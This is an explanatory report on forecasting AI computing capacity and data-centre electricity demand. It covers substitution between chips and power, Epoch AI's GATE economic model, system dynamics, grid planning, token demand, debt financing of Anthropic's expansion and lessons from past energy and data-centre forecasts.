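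One developer can also grow by taking over another's chips. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from xAI, Anthropic's computing increased but the three companies' combined total did not. Adding up each company's growth rate would count those chips as new.

The same check works for individual plans. OpenAI has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, and efficiency improves by 40% a year, OpenAI would have about 22 million H100-equivalents. World operating capacity would be about 108 million if it grew 2.6-fold a year from 16 million. OpenAI's share would then rise from 11% to 20%, which is large but possible. If Anthropic expanded to the same size, the two would still use less than half of the total.

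After that, the leading developers would have much less room to grow faster than the industry. Epoch AI does not expect AI progress to stop then, since developers would still be adding better chips each year.

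## Modelling the whole system, with prices and feedback

When power runs short, developers can pay more for it, buy chips that need less of it, or raise their own prices until some customers leave. A system-level model has an equation for each of these responses, and can also include lead times and the revenue that pays for the next round of orders. Trend lines and separate limits for chips, power and construction don't show how far the responses will go.

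### Fixed proportions or substitution

How much a shortage costs depends on how easily buyers can replace one input with another. The minimum rule assumes that they can't do so at all:

output = min(chips, power)

Economists call this a Leontief production function. The usual alternative is a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

output = (a × chips^ρ + b × power^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a and b are the two inputs' shares of total cost when supplies are in balance, and they add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If it is 0.5, a 10% rise in the price of power relative to chips leads buyers to use about 5% less power per chip. As the elasticity falls towards zero, the CES function approaches the minimum rule.

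Suppose again that manufacturers can deliver chips for 10 GW and utilities can supply 6 GW, and that there are plenty of buildings. Power makes up 15% of total cost. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and output as a share of the planned amount is:

1 ÷ (0.85 ÷ 1 + 0.15 ÷ 0.6) = 0.91

| Elasticity of substitution | Computing, as GW of normal operation | Loss from the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum rule) | 6.0 | 40% |
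| 0.1 | 7.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 9.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 9.3 | 7% |

The same shortage therefore reduces output by 40% under one assumption and by less than 10% under another. Getting 9.1 GW worth of computing from 6 GW requires each operation to use about a third less energy. Operators can save some energy within days by running chips more slowly, but they need newer chips for the rest. If chips' energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, cutting the energy per operation by a third takes about 15 months. The elasticity is therefore close to zero over a week and much higher over several years.

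The shortage also raises the value of power. An extra gigawatt is worth 2.3 times its normal price with an elasticity of 0.5, and almost seven times under fixed proportions, because it then puts idle chips to work. Suppose suppliers eventually provide about 40% more power if the price doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, supply then rises from 6 GW to 7.6 GW after the lead time, the price settles at about 1.6 times its normal level, and output reaches 9.5 GW. These elasticities are invented, but a system-level model has to include a figure for every such response.

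### What more power would cost

For power, we can compare the price of new supply with what developers already spend. An H100 costs about $30,000 and needs 1.7 kilowatts. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI put the cost of building a gas plant with carbon capture at about $2,500 per kilowatt, or roughly $4,000 per chip, and added $2,000 for running it:

($4,000 + $2,000) ÷ $30,000 = 20%

Without carbon capture, a plant costs about $900 per kilowatt and the total falls to about 12%. The higher figure is theoretical, because nobody had deployed gas plants with carbon capture at scale.

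The calculation assigns the full cost of the plant to one set of chips, although a plant can outlast several sets. But $2,000 covers less than two years of running at 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, Epoch AI's figure for operation with carbon capture. Four years would cost about $5,000.

Epoch AI expected the share to rise from 20% to 40% by 2030 because computing per dollar was doubling every two years and computing per watt only every three. After six years, a dollar would buy eight times as much computing and each unit of computing would need a quarter of the power, so each dollar spent on chips would require twice as much power. Epoch AI's more recent rates are 30% a year for computing per dollar and 40% for computing per watt. At those rates, the power needed per dollar of chips would fall by about a third over the same period, and the share would fall to 13%. On either set of rates, developers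 who can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

Cloud companies may still be unable to get the power in time. Epoch AI thought that expanding the supply by more than about 100 GW would take unprecedented effort. New gas plants also need wells and pipelines, and the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, named pipelines as a possible obstacle. Existing coal plants could generate more, since they were running at about 50% of capacity, down from 70% in 2008. Using them more would avoid the wait for new plants but conflict with the cloud companies' climate pledges.

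### What money can do for memory and lithography

Higher memory prices are unlikely to deter chip buyers. At $15 per gigabyte, the HBM in an H200 costs about $2,100, so doubling the memory price would add only about 7% to a $30,000 chip. Chip designers can therefore outbid makers of phones and computers for memory, but this mostly moves the shortage to those makers. To increase total supply, manufacturers have to build factories, which typically takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, according to figures that Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) cites.

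TSMC's history gives a rough measure of how much logic wafer capacity grows with capital spending. From 2014 to 2023, its capital spending grew 15% a year and its wafer capacity grew 8% a year. Epoch AI extended this ratio and estimated that if spending grew 50% a year, capacity would grow 27% a year. After five years at those rates, TSMC would be spending 7.6 times as much each year and have 3.3 times the capacity. The ratio comes from a decade of much slower growth, so it may not hold during a boom.

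Lithography capacity is even harder to expand by spending more, because ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. A chip maker that offers more may get a machine sooner, but at first this only changes who receives it. Higher prices could also pay for more production at ASML and its suppliers, but the size and timing of that increase are among the least certain numbers in any model of chip supply.

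### GATE, a model of AI and the economy

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) is Epoch AI's most complete model of the link between computing and revenue. Its equations describe the world economy, and users can run them with their own assumptions. In the model, investment pays for computing hardware and research into better chips and software. More computing allows developers to train more capable AI models, which can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. Output rises, and part of it goes into the next round of investment.

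GATE uses a single planner, instead of companies and markets, to decide how much the world consumes and invests each year. The planner also divides computing between training and running models. It aims to maximise the value of consumption over time, with next year's consumption counting about 5% less than this year's.

All supply bottlenecks enter through one equation, which makes computing more expensive the faster the world tries to add it. If x is the year's new computing as a share of the existing stock, then:

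cost per unit ÷ normal cost = ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × x)

The modellers chose values of χ above 2, so total cost rises more than quadratically when growth is fast. With a = 1 and χ = 3, for example, each unit costs 1.6 times the normal amount if a year's additions equal half the existing stock. In 2025 the industry added about 13 million H100-equivalents to a stock of about 7 million, so x was 1.9 and each unit would cost about four times the normal amount.

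This equation can slow growth, but it can't show whether memory, packaging or power is responsible. It also has no lead times, so the planner pays more for fast growth and receives the computing at once. In practice, a developer waiting for an electrical transformer may be unable to shorten the wait at any price. The *GATE* paper leaves electricity and chip-making capacity to future work.

GATE does include substitution, but between the tasks that make up human work. The default substitution parameter, ρ, is −0.65, which gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. If AI could do a third of all tasks in unlimited amounts, and people kept doing the rest as before, the economy's effective supply of labour would rise only 1.9-fold, because the remaining tasks would limit it.

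Even so, Epoch AI reported that automation in the model raises economic growth to 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, argued that the results support much larger investment in AI. One reason is that the model's planner counts the benefits of AI to everyone, while a company counts only its own profits. The basic version also assumes that the planner knows how much computing each further step of automation will take. Turning on the uncertainty setting or reducing the return that the planner expects from research lowers investment.

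Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought it was better than earlier models at representing how revenue from automation pays for more chip factories. He spent about three hours on the paper and skipped or skimmed some sections.

### System dynamics

System dynamics represents an industry as stocks, such as installed chips, and the flows that increase or reduce them. It emphasises feedback loops and delays. The 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* made the method famous by applying it to world population and industry.

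*Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) models AI's growth with diagrams in which arrows show how one factor raises or lowers another. In the basic pattern, a reinforcing loop drives growth until the system approaches the capacity of its environment, where barriers slow it down. The barriers listed for AI are diminishing returns to larger models, a shortage of data, weak returns for investors, a shortage of energy, pressure to account for environmental damage, and organised public resistance. Forecasts based on chips and power rarely include the last two, although local opposition can stop a data centre that has enough of both.

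Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that the industry's responses to these limits sustain its growth only for a time, while communities and the environment bear much of the resulting harm. They warn of overshoot and collapse and want companies to put sustainability ahead of scale. Their diagrams show the direction of each effect but not its size, so they can't show when growth will slow or which limit the industry will reach first.

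Construction delays can turn a power shortage into a surplus. Suppose demand is 10 GW, supply is 6 GW, and a new plant takes three years to build. If utilities order the missing 4 GW every year until the shortage ends, they place three orders before the first plant opens. Supply then rises to 10 GW, 14 GW and 18 GW, nearly twice what customers need. If the utilities subtract what they have already ordered, supply stops at 10 GW. A first-year calculation that takes the lowest of the separate limits would show the shortage but not the possible surplus.

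Schneider Electric has also used system dynamics to build scenarios of AI's electricity use, ranging from sustainable growth to an energy crisis. The company sells power and cooling equipment to data centres, so it has a commercial interest in how the industry plans for them.

### Power-system planning models

Utilities and grid operators use planning models to decide which plants and lines to build. The model searches for the cheapest combination that meets demand in every hour:

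minimise: cost of building + cost of running

subject to: supply ≥ demand in every hour, and no plant or line exceeds its capacity

Besides the plan, the solution gives a shadow price for each limit, which is the amount saved by raising that limit by one unit. If another megawatt of capacity on a full line would save $50,000 a year, the line's shadow price is $50,000 per megawatt per year. A line with spare capacity has a shadow price of zero. A planning model can therefore show which constraints bind in the power system and how much relaxing each one would save.

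A whole-system model that works hour by hour can find capacity that an annual total does not show. Suppose that a region can supply 100 GW, and that its other customers use 95 GW for 50 hours a year and at most 85 GW the rest of the time. The region can serve 5 GW of data centres that run constantly. If the data centres agree to cut back to 5 GW during those 50 hours, it can serve 15 GW without a new power plant. The cutback would reduce their annual energy use by less than 0.5%.

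Planners usually enter data-centre demand as a fixed number, which makes planning models weaker for forecasting AI compute. The model then shows how to supply, for example, 60 GW and at what cost, but not whether developers would still order the chips at that price. To include this response, a forecaster has to enter the model's prices and dates in a model of demand, put the new demand back into the planning model, and repeat until the two models' results match.

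### Demand for tokens

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, also examines demand. It compares how many tokens the world's chips can produce with how many users want. To estimate supply, Emberson and Sevilla imagined all 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 running Kimi K2.6, a large open model. These chips provided about 40% of the world's AI computing speed.

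A chip answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt, which mostly takes arithmetic, and then produces the answer token by token, which mostly takes fast access to memory. An operator can overlap the stages for different users, so the slower resource sets the pace. For a rack of 72 chips serving B users at once, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the basic calculation is:

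time per batch = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

Memory speed is the limit up to about 870 users, and arithmetic speed is the limit beyond that. Emberson and Sevilla also allowed for a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. They then adjusted the calculation to fit 111 benchmark runs. The fit implied that chips achieve 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Most of the benchmarks ran on systems much smaller than a full rack, so the final figures are partly extrapolated.

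The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of long coding sessions. Emberson and Sevilla estimate that supply grows 3.4-fold a year.

Their evidence on demand is weaker. The tokens that Google processes have grown about tenfold in a year, and so has one estimate of the world total. For the level, they used software engineers. If all those who use AI daily used it as heavily as Meta's staff, or as heavily as Apple reportedly allows some engineers to, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. At these growth rates, demand gains on supply by a factor of about 2.9 a year, which gives the following times from the end of 2025 until demand overtakes supply:

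| Prompt length | Supply, tokens per second | If demand starts at 200 million | If demand starts at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | Already short |

Including the world's other chips would add as much as ten months to each figure, but developers need some chips for training. The date is therefore very uncertain, even if both growth rates are right. The tenfold growth is also hard to interpret because it may come largely from small models, which need far less compute per token.

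More importantly, these are estimates of demand at current prices. If demand reached twice the supply, and each 10% rise in price reduced use by about 10%, the price would have to double to balance supply and demand. If each 10% rise reduced use by only about 5%, the price would have to quadruple. Emberson and Sevilla expect large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which are improving quickly.

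A shortage may not show up in prices at first. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. An expert explained in *What is the AI compute crunch* (Scientific American) that a subscriber who uses a model ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same monthly fee. Providers therefore limit use or send simple questions to smaller models. A forecasting model fitted only to prices would underestimate this kind of shortage.

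### Borrowing against future revenue

Axios notes that developers have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. They often have to buy it before they have the money, too. Lenders can supply that money, as with the nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. Epoch AI found that investors fund the chips by lending to a company created for the purpose, which buys racks of Google's processors and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the equipment they can claim after a default grows with the loan.

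Companies at five sites finance the buildings by borrowing against future rent from Fluidstack, which supplies the space to Anthropic. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

Growth in revenue makes such debt much easier to repay. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at 6% interest would cost about $8 billion a year. That was nearly all of Anthropic's annualised revenue when it announced the programme, but about a sixth of the $47 billion it had reached by May 2026. Interest rates matter less, since paying the higher rate that lenders charged without Broadcom's support on the largest part of the chip debt, $24 billion, would add $660 million a year.

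Raising enough money could still be a problem. Broadcom and the lenders describe the deal as the first of a series that could finance more than 20 GW by 2028. The chips and buildings in Anthropic's programme cost roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, so 20 GW would cost about $900 billion. The Information, a technology news site, describes capital as the main bottleneck and cites a projection that implies about $7 trillion of investment by 2030. Its report drew on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which need outside capital to buy the chips they rent out. Capital may be the main bottleneck for smaller companies like these but not for a leading developer backed by Google and Broadcom, which can borrow on terms they can't get.

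The same feedback could work in reverse. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might miss payments just as used chips lost value and its suppliers' sales declined, so the lenders' protections could all weaken at the same time. Both this study and the one on tokens appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, whose articles give their authors' views and not necessarily the institute's.

### How far to trust the models

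The main objection to system-level models is that many of their parameters are poorly measured. The *GATE* paper acknowledges this for several important ones, including the cost of expanding computing quickly. GATE permits values from 0.001 to 1,000 for the productivity of hardware research. Its default elasticity between tasks comes from a survey of past estimates for whole economies, but GATE applies it to far larger increases in the supply of some kinds of work than any in those data. The economist Ben Golub, another of Epoch AI's reviewers, called the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial.

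A model with many uncertain parameters can also fit almost any history. GATE has more than forty, according to Epoch AI. Its modellers set the initial share of automated tasks to match current spending on computing, and the productivity of hardware research to match recent progress in chips, so GATE's agreement with those figures is not evidence that the model is accurate.

There are few ways to test GATE against real data. It has no market prices, wages or interest rates to compare with actual ones, and most of its results concern the distant future. One exception is its default scenario, in which the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, according to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model. Growth near the usual 3% would be strong evidence against that scenario, though a user could then choose other settings.

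Epoch AI replies that GATE's results are forecasts conditional on chosen assumptions, not the institute's own predictions. It recommends the model for studying the general pattern of automation and says the numbers are much less reliable. It also warns that the software sometimes fails to find the best solution, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result holds. Golub defends the exercise by arguing that modelling has to start somewhere and that explicit equations give critics something definite to dispute.

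That defence justifies using a model to explore how the parts of the industry interact, but not relying on a particular date or quantity. It also applies to the simpler methods, because a forecaster who uses the minimum rule assumes an elasticity of zero, usually without measuring it. The modellers propose adding markets to GATE, so that users could check its prices early, and comparing the past performance of rival models. For AI compute, a fair test would be to set every parameter with data up to the end of 2024 and then predict the chip sales, rental prices and power contracts of 2025 and 2026.

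## What past energy forecasts got right and wrong

Governments, utilities and research institutes have published forecasts of energy demand, prices and new power plants for decades, long enough for researchers to compare many of them with what happened. Energy modellers also argued for almost twenty years about whether to model individual technologies or the whole economy. Forecasters of AI compute face a similar choice.

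### The dispute over energy models

The dispute was over what energy economists call "bottom-up" technology models, which describe individual power stations, boilers and car engines by their cost and efficiency, and "top-down" economy-wide models, which work through prices, output and trade.

In the 1980s and 1990s the main disagreement was about energy efficiency. Technology models showed that households and companies could save a lot of energy at a profit. Economy-wide models generally assumed that competitive markets had already taken every profitable opportunity, which ruled out such savings. *Hybrid Modeling* (Hourcade, Jaccard and colleagues, 2006) traces the disagreement to what each kind of model leaves out.

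A technology model can show that a new boiler would pay for itself, but it leaves out reasons the owner might keep the old one, such as the risk or inconvenience of changing it. It also leaves out the extra heating people use when heating gets cheaper, and any effect on the rest of the economy. These models therefore tended to make cuts in greenhouse gases look cheap, or even profitable.

Economy-wide models include such responses, but modellers often estimate them from historical data. For example, if a 10% rise in the price of coal power used to reduce its use by 3%, the model applies the same figure to 2040, when buyers may have alternatives that did not exist when the data were collected. This made cuts in coal use look expensive. The models can also underestimate the cost of cuts, because modellers tend to assume that markets adapt smoothly and that companies foresee changes. Over long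 periods, an economy-wide model may even project growth that no feasible energy system could supply.

Hourcade and colleagues propose judging a model by whether it describes technologies explicitly, represents buyers' decisions realistically, and includes effects on the whole economy. A count of packaging wafers and megawatts meets only the first standard. GATE, the model of AI and economic growth, has the opposite weakness, since it includes the whole economy but no power stations or chip factories.

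Hybrid models are designed to fill these gaps. WITCH, for example, puts a detailed description of energy supply inside a model of economic growth. Another group linked two existing models of transport. The economy-wide model estimates how much people will travel, an intermediate step divides the travel among cars, trains and planes, and a technology model determines which vehicles are used. The technology model's results then change how easily better equipment can replace fuel in the economy-wide model.

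Böhringer and Löschel worked out how to include hard capacity limits in a model with market prices. As in a power-system planning model, a limit has a shadow price only when it binds:

shadow price × unused capacity = 0

A model of AI compute that applied this rule to packaging, memory and power would show which one is the binding constraint and how that changes as buyers respond to prices.

Ghersi and Hourcade fitted the usual substitution formula, which assumes a constant elasticity, to the same engineering data as their own model and compared the two at a range of carbon prices. The constant-elasticity formula generally underestimated the cost of moderate to high carbon prices because the cheap ways of saving energy run out. It could make a similar error for a power shortage at a data centre. An operator can slow its chips a little and lose little computation, but each further power saving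 loses more, so assuming a constant elasticity between chips and power may underestimate the loss in a severe shortage.

These comparisons are between models, so they don't show that hybrids forecast better. For that, we need forecasts that we can check against outcomes.

### Solar power and falling costs

Solar power is the best-known case of forecasts that were too low. *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* (Creutzig et al., 2017) found that models had consistently underestimated how much solar capacity the world would install. In an article republished by RenewEconomy, Creutzig writes that the International Energy Agency (IEA) and even Greenpeace, which had no bias against solar, made this mistake in their projections.

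Creutzig and colleagues attribute the growth largely to rapid technological learning and to policies that supported solar in particular. Modellers often describe learning as a fixed percentage fall in cost each time total production doubles:

cost = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

A tenfold rise in production is 3.3 doublings, which cuts the cost by about half at a learning rate of 20%. Lower costs attract more buyers, and their orders reduce costs again. A model that holds costs fixed, or lowers them slowly regardless of production, leaves out this loop. It projects low solar sales because its costs stay high, even though higher sales would have lowered them.

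The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Importance of solar energy underestimated by a factor of three* (2017) reports that Creutzig and colleagues expected solar to supply 30% to 50% of the world's electricity in 2050, compared with 5% to 17% in earlier projections. Actual installations, which were already above the earlier projections, are stronger evidence than this difference between forecasts.

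Agreement among the forecasters was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Creutzig notes that modellers often used the IEA's scenarios to calibrate the UN climate panel's, so an error in one could pass to the other. Forecasts of AI compute have a similar problem because many rely on Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales and efficiency.

### Utilities and electricity demand

US utilities have more often overestimated growth than underestimated it. Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, collected the forecasts that 14 utilities and grid operators, covering about three-quarters of US generation, filed with the federal energy regulator. Generation rose slowly from 2009 to 2023, and the forecasts were typically too high.

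*Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast* (Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues) found the same pattern at Georgia Power. The utility's ten-year forecasts of peak demand were consistently too high from 2007 to 2016. From 2017 they were much closer, until the 2023 forecast turned sharply upwards. According to Koomey and colleagues, that forecast had total generation rising about 75% by 2033.

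Guaranteed profits on new plants give a utility a reason to forecast high, but they can't fully explain the high forecasts, because Georgia Power had the same incentive after 2017, when its forecasts improved. Utilities may also have been slow to notice that demand had changed. ARI, an AI policy group, describes such a failure in the 1970s. Electricity use had grown in step with the economy for two decades, and utilities built plants expecting that to continue. Their forecasters overlooked slower economic growth and changes in industry, an error known as "assumption drag".

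A high forecast can also be a reasonable plan. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026), forecasting too much demand leads to costly overinvestment, while forecasting too little raises the risk of blackouts. If the two costs differ, the cheapest plan is to build enough capacity to meet demand with a probability of:

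cost of a shortage ÷ (cost of a shortage + cost of a surplus)

If a gigawatt of shortage costs four times as much as a gigawatt of excess capacity, a utility should build enough for an 80% chance of meeting demand. Its plans will then exceed actual demand four times out of five, even if its demand forecast is unbiased. A forecaster of AI compute who treats such a plan as the most likely outcome will overestimate electricity demand.

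London Economics International warns that if data centres don't appear as expected, other customers would probably bear the cost of expanding the power supply. Because data centres are so large, a given percentage error in forecasting their demand does more damage than the same error for ordinary customers.

Forecasts have risen quickly since 2022. The consultancy Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) adds up the five-year forecasts of growth in US summer peak demand:

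| Year of forecast | Expected growth in five years |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 GW |
| 2023 | 38 GW |
| 2024 | 64 GW |
| 2025 | 166 GW |

Data centres account for roughly 90 GW of the utilities' latest figure. Slides from NASEO (2026), the association of state energy officials, compare this with two benchmarks of about 60 and 65 GW, one of them based on chip shipments. Judged by those benchmarks, the utilities' data-centre figure is 40% to 50% too high.

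Despite past errors, the jump in the 2023 forecasts looks about right so far for the country as a whole, though two years is a short test. The 2023 forecasts that Koomey and colleagues collected implied growth of about 2.4% a year, far above the recent trend. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, 2026), a talk to Ohio manufacturers, reports that US electricity use grew 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, after an average of 0.3% a year from 2005 to 2023.

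### A simulation of the Southeast

Manickaraj and colleagues estimated how likely the utilities' new forecasts were to come true. They started with the 4.3 GW of data centres in Alabama, Georgia and the Carolinas in 2025 and ran 100,000 simulations of growth. Each simulation used one growth rate to 2030 and a lower one afterwards, drawn from 15 published forecasts. Only 218 simulations, about one in 500, exceeded the 14.3 GW total that the utilities expected by 2031.

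This result depends heavily on when the faster growth ends. At 27% a year, the highest rate on the list, 4.3 GW grows to 11.2 GW by 2029. That matches the top of the published range, but the range then rises by only 6% in 2030, so the simulation seems to have switched to the lower rates a year early. Another year at 27% would bring the total to 14.2 GW in 2030, and almost any growth in 2031 would take it past the utilities' figure of 14.3 GW. If each rate is equally likely, about one run in 15 would then exceed that figure.

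The required growth rate also depends on the starting point. Adding 10 GW takes growth of 22% a year from a base of 4.3 GW, but only 16% from 6.7 GW. Utility filings suggested that the Southeast already had 5.1 to 6.7 GW. The simulation also assumes that the Southeast grows at the same pace as the country and the world, although developers could choose to build a larger share of their data centres there.

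The utilities may be wrong, and the filings show that Georgia Power overestimated demand for years. But the odds of one in 500 mostly reflect other people's forecasts, and drawing from those forecasts 100,000 times won't reveal any error they share.

### Accurate totals with inaccurate parts

Forecasts of total US energy use have been more accurate than forecasts for individual sectors. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts* (Winebrake and Sakva, 2006) examined federal forecasts made between 1982 and 2003 for homes, businesses, industry and transport. The errors in total consumption were small because much larger errors in the separate sectors cancelled out. In a related thesis, Sakva (2005) found that forecasts of energy prices were the least accurate, with errors of up to 250%.

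Errors can cancel when forecasters multiply estimates as well as when they add them. If a forecaster overestimates economic output by 15% and underestimates energy used per dollar of output by 15%, the forecast of total energy use will be only about 2% too low. The forecaster may then trust a model that is wrong about both the economy and energy efficiency.

Many of the errors were systematic, persisting in the same direction. *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand*, a study of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), found that the errors were highly consistent for 14 combinations of fuel and sector, with some as large as 7% a year. The EIA's projections for residential electricity and renewable power, among others, showed significant bias over the full five years studied.

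The EIA says it usually overestimated how fast energy prices would rise because technology improved more quickly than it assumed, the oil exporters' cartel OPEC lost market power in the mid-1980s, and producers had spare capacity. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* also says that the agency's projections show what might happen under current laws and known technology, not what will happen. That is a fair defence when a new law changes the outcome, but it is less convincing for technical progress, which a forecaster could have expected in some form.

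The record of past energy forecasts gives some support to forecasting a total directly, as a top-down forecast of AI compute does, but less to treating an accurate total as evidence that the estimates of its parts are accurate. A forecaster needs accurate estimates of the parts to tell whether power or chip packaging will run short.

Errors are also less likely to cancel when a forecast takes the lowest of several limits. Suppose chips, power and buildings would each allow 30 GW, and a forecaster estimates 36, 24 and 30 GW. The errors cancel in the sum, which is correct at 90 GW. But the forecast is the lowest estimate, 24 GW, which is 20% too low because the high estimate for chips doesn't offset the low one for power.

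### Data centres from 1999 to 2018

Data-centre electricity is the closest precedent for AI compute, and its forecasts have failed in both directions. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills published an article in *Forbes* called "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". Koomey, who helped to refute the claims at the time, compares them with later measurements:

| Claim around 1999 | Claimed share of US electricity | Measured share |
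|---|---|---|
| The internet | 8% | 1% |
| All computers | 13% | 3% |
| All computers in 10 to 20 years | 50% | Far below this |

The starting figures were therefore four to eight times too high before anyone extrapolated them. People also claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing nearly 13-fold a year, when it was doubling about once a year. Even now, all computing uses only about 6% of the world's electricity, according to Koomey (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, a guide for regulators that he and colleagues wrote with the research group GridLab.

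The concern had some basis, since data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005. But companies then worked on efficiency, and growth slowed. Koomey, Schmidt and Das, citing a 2020 study by Masanet and colleagues, report that electricity use grew little from 2010 to 2018, even though demand for computing rose rapidly.

Researchers found this by counting equipment instead of extrapolating internet traffic. The basic calculation is:

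electricity = servers × average power per server × hours × overhead for cooling and power losses

Suppose a million old servers draw 300 watts each and building overhead adds 50%. Together they use 3.9 TWh a year. If half as many newer servers can do the same work at 350 watts each, with overhead adding only 20%, they use 1.8 TWh a year. The amount of work could then double, and electricity use would still be below its original level.

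In *AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton attributes the years of flat data centre energy use to companies moving their work from their own server rooms to large cloud data centres, running several virtual servers on one machine, and buying more efficient equipment. An extrapolation of internet traffic missed all of these savings.

Estimating energy use by counting equipment takes better data than most forecasters had. Mytton reviewed 258 estimates of data-centre energy use from 46 publications and found only two sources reliable. One was Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), whose forecasts changed completely within a few years.

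### From a flat outlook to a steep one

In 2016 Berkeley Lab expected US data-centre electricity use to stay roughly flat. In December 2024 the lab reported that use had tripled over the past decade and could double or triple again by 2028. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, 2025) puts use at 176 TWh in 2023 and projects 325 to 580 TWh in 2028.

The flat outlook was reasonable for several years. By Koomey's figures, data centres still used only about 2% of US electricity in 2020, but their share was 4.4% in 2023. The main change was the new use of computing for AI. In 2018 almost all of the country's 16.3 million servers were conventional. By 2024 there were 30.9 million servers, and 4.2 million of them had AI chips or similar accelerators, which draw much more power.

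Several of the same researchers worked on both reports, and both counted equipment, so the difference did not come from a change of method or school of thought. An equipment count can measure present electricity use well, but projecting future use requires a sales forecast, which can't include large sales of a product that does not yet have a large market. Smith says projections three or four years ahead can use chip orders and buildings under construction, while longer ones are much more speculative.

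Berkeley Lab revised its estimates again in June 2026. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) put US data centers' electricity use in 2024 at 192 TWh, at the low end of the earlier report's range, partly because fewer AI chips had shipped in 2023 and 2024 than Berkeley Lab had thought. But its main projection for 2028 is 464 TWh, near the middle of the earlier range. The projection rises to 649 TWh by 2030, or almost 12% of US electricity.

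Changes in the chips make these forecasts hard to compare. Since the earlier report, market researchers had cut their forecast of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised their forecast of revenue, because they now expected companies to buy fewer but larger and more expensive chips. A forecaster who updated the number of chips but kept the old power rating for each would have wrongly concluded that electricity demand was falling sharply.

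Smith and colleagues also changed one assumption at a time to see how much it mattered:

| Change from the main projection | Electricity use in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 649 TWh |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh |
| 15% more custom chips, such as Google's | 664 TWh |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 TWh |
| Servers that run AI models work harder and use more power when idle | 782 TWh |
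| All changes that lower the result | 521 TWh |
| All changes that raise the result | 843 TWh |

How operators use the servers matters more than the number of chips. The last two rows also include uncertainty about server life and training. None of the scenarios includes a shortage of grid power, new regulation or a technical breakthrough, so even the full range covers only a continuation of current trends.

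Other forecasters reach very different figures for 2030. In early 2025, the IEA used a method similar to Berkeley Lab's and projected about 430 TWh, a third less than the new projection. According to Smith and colleagues, such forecasts are sensitive to assumptions about chip and server shipments. EPRI starts from existing and announced construction projects and gets 383 to 793 TWh, according to Mytton. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) puts the new range 60% above its previous scenarios.

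There is already some evidence that recent forecasts were too low. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports that grid power supplied to US data centres rose 25% in 2025 to about 64 GW, more than the company had estimated in June of that year. Its figures include cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley Lab leaves out.

### Will efficiency catch up again?

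Koomey thinks that the usual forecasts are probably near the high end of what will happen. He argues that developers charge far less for AI than it costs them to provide, that public resistance is growing, and that smaller models can do more of the work. In the guide with GridLab, he and his colleagues advise regulators to examine the assumptions about both demand and efficiency, and to look for duplicate requests from developers. His basic formula is:

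electricity use = computing done ÷ computing per unit of electricity

If computing doubles every year and efficiency improves by 40% a year, electricity use grows by 43% a year. If computing grows by only 40%, electricity use stays flat. A forecast of electricity use therefore depends on the difference between two fast growth rates, and a modest error in either can change the forecast from rapid growth to none.

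Koomey's scepticism has a good record, and he recommends a wide range of scenarios instead of a low forecast. But his 2025 report with Schmidt and Das concluded that national data showed no rapid growth in electricity demand, using data that ended in 2023, just before growth resumed. Nvidia paid for the report, and it benefits if regulators worry less about the power its chips need.

Mytton suggests that the energy savings of the 2010s may not be repeated, because the largest came from moving work out of inefficient server rooms, and AI developers use efficient data centres from the start. Further savings have to come from better chips, smaller models and fuller use of equipment. He still doubts the highest projections, because high costs give companies a strong reason to find such savings.

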